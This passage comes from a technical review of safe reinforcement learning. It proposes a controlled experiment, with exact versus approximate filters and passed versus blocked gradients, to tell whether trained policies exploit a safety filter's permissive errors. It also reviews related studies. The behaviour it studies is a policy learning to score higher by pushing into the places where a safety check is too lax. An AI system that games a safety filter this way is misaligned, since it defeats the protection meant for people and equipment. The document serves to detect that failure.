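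Trakas and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed bounds are wrong. In a stricter setting with p = 20%, they set the assumed increase in risk to zero, so that certificates never lapsed. The risk limit then failed at some step in 16% of corridor drives and 5.5% of maze drives. When the disturbance could drift ten times faster, the figures were 20% and 12%. With the correct bounds, the faster drift caused no such failures, but the average reserve was almost as large as the full reserve, so certification brought no benefit. The method also requires knowing the full reserve in advance. It can make a worst-case bound on the error less conservative, but an engineer who has no such bound cannot use it.

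### An experiment that would isolate exploitation

A direct test would train policies under four conditions, using either an exact or an approximate filter and either passing gradients through it or blocking them. All four would use the same task, starting weights, random seeds and number of training steps. To block gradients, the experimenter would treat the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm should have a deterministic policy, because Markgraf and colleagues proved that, for some algorithms with stochastic policies, passing gradients and blocking them produce identical updates. If training also adjusts the filter's coefficients, two more runs should keep them fixed.

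The task must offer a choice between places where the filter is accurate and places where it is too lax. Suppose a robot can work along the left or right part of a wall and earns one point per m/s toward the wall. The maximum safe speed is 0.5 m/s on the left and 0.4 m/s on the right. The approximate filter enforces the correct limit on the left but allows 0.9 m/s on the right. A policy should learn to go left if trained through the exact filter and right if trained through the approximate one.

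The experimenter then runs both trained policies behind both filters. Behind the approximate filter, the policy that goes right scores 0.9 with a permissive error of 0.5, while the other scores 0.5 with no error. Behind the exact filter, the policy that goes right scores 0.4. This is exploitation because that policy has more permissive error and its advantage depends on that error.

Suppose instead that the safe speed on the right is 0.6 m/s. Both policies should then go right, and if both propose at least 0.9 m/s, both have a permissive error of 0.3 m/s behind the approximate filter. The filter is as permissive as before, but the failure is ordinary filter error because training through the approximation did not increase it. An intervention penalty could change this result by training the exact-filter policy to propose 0.6 m/s, so the penalty's weight must be the same in all conditions.

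In at least one version of the task, violations should not end the episode or reduce the reward. Otherwise the objective may cancel the incentive that the experiment is meant to detect.

The experimenter should save each policy at regular intervals and measure the gap at the states it visits and the actions the filter returns. This requires an accurate checker that shares no learned model, training data or solver with the filter. The checker must not influence training or the choice of which saved policy to report, because it would then become part of the outer optimization. The experimenter should also use it to measure the gap on a fixed set of states and actions, where any change means that the filter itself has changed. If the gap changes only at visited states, the policy is leading to different states or actions.

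Even a good checker may be uncertain about some actions. For example, the rollout check in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* can reject a safe action if its fallback policy is poor. Trakas and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds for their uncertain risk estimates. They count an event as confirmed if it occurs with the lower bound, and as possible if it occurs with the upper bound. The same method would show whether a difference between two policies is larger than the checker's error.

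| Result when both policies run behind the approximate filter | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The policy trained through it has more permissive error and a higher score, and the advantage shrinks or disappears behind the exact filter | Exploitation |
| Both policies have about the same permissive error | Ordinary filter error |
| The policy trained through it has more permissive error but no higher score | A side effect of training, without evidence that the objective rewarded the error |
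| Neither has permissive error, but the filter corrects many actions | Reliance on the filter |

If the excess error appears only when gradients pass through the filter, the derivative is probably important for finding it. Rewards alone are enough to find it if it also appears when gradients are blocked. If passing gradients changes the score by a similar amount with both filters, that would suggest a general effect on learning, such as the damage that Cinun and Hu observed.

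A rise in permissive error during training does not establish exploitation, because a policy trained through the exact filter might show the same rise when it runs behind the approximate one. Differences in learning speed can also distort the comparison between the two policies. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, policies on the circle task learned much faster with the rollout-based filter than with the learned one. After equal training, one policy might have less permissive error only because it is less skilled. Plotting the error against each policy's score behind the exact filter, as well as against training steps, would help separate exploitation from differences in skill.

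### The closest existing tests

None of the studies discussed here combined all four conditions with a swap of the trained policies. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* comes close on filter accuracy, because it compared its two filters using the same training budget, network size and number of seeds. But it neither passed gradients through the filters nor swapped the trained policies.

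*FAITH* trained the same algorithm through exact, learned and simplified filters, but did not pass gradients through the filters or swap policies between them. Swapping would be easy to add, but it might reveal little on the cart task, where a policy has hardly any choice about where to seek reward. A task that let the policy choose between regions where the filter is accurate and regions where it is lax would be more informative.

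Like Cinun and Hu, Markgraf and colleagues varied the gradient but not the filter's accuracy. Their experiments show how gradients affect learning but cannot show whether passing gradients through an inaccurate filter makes its permissive errors larger.
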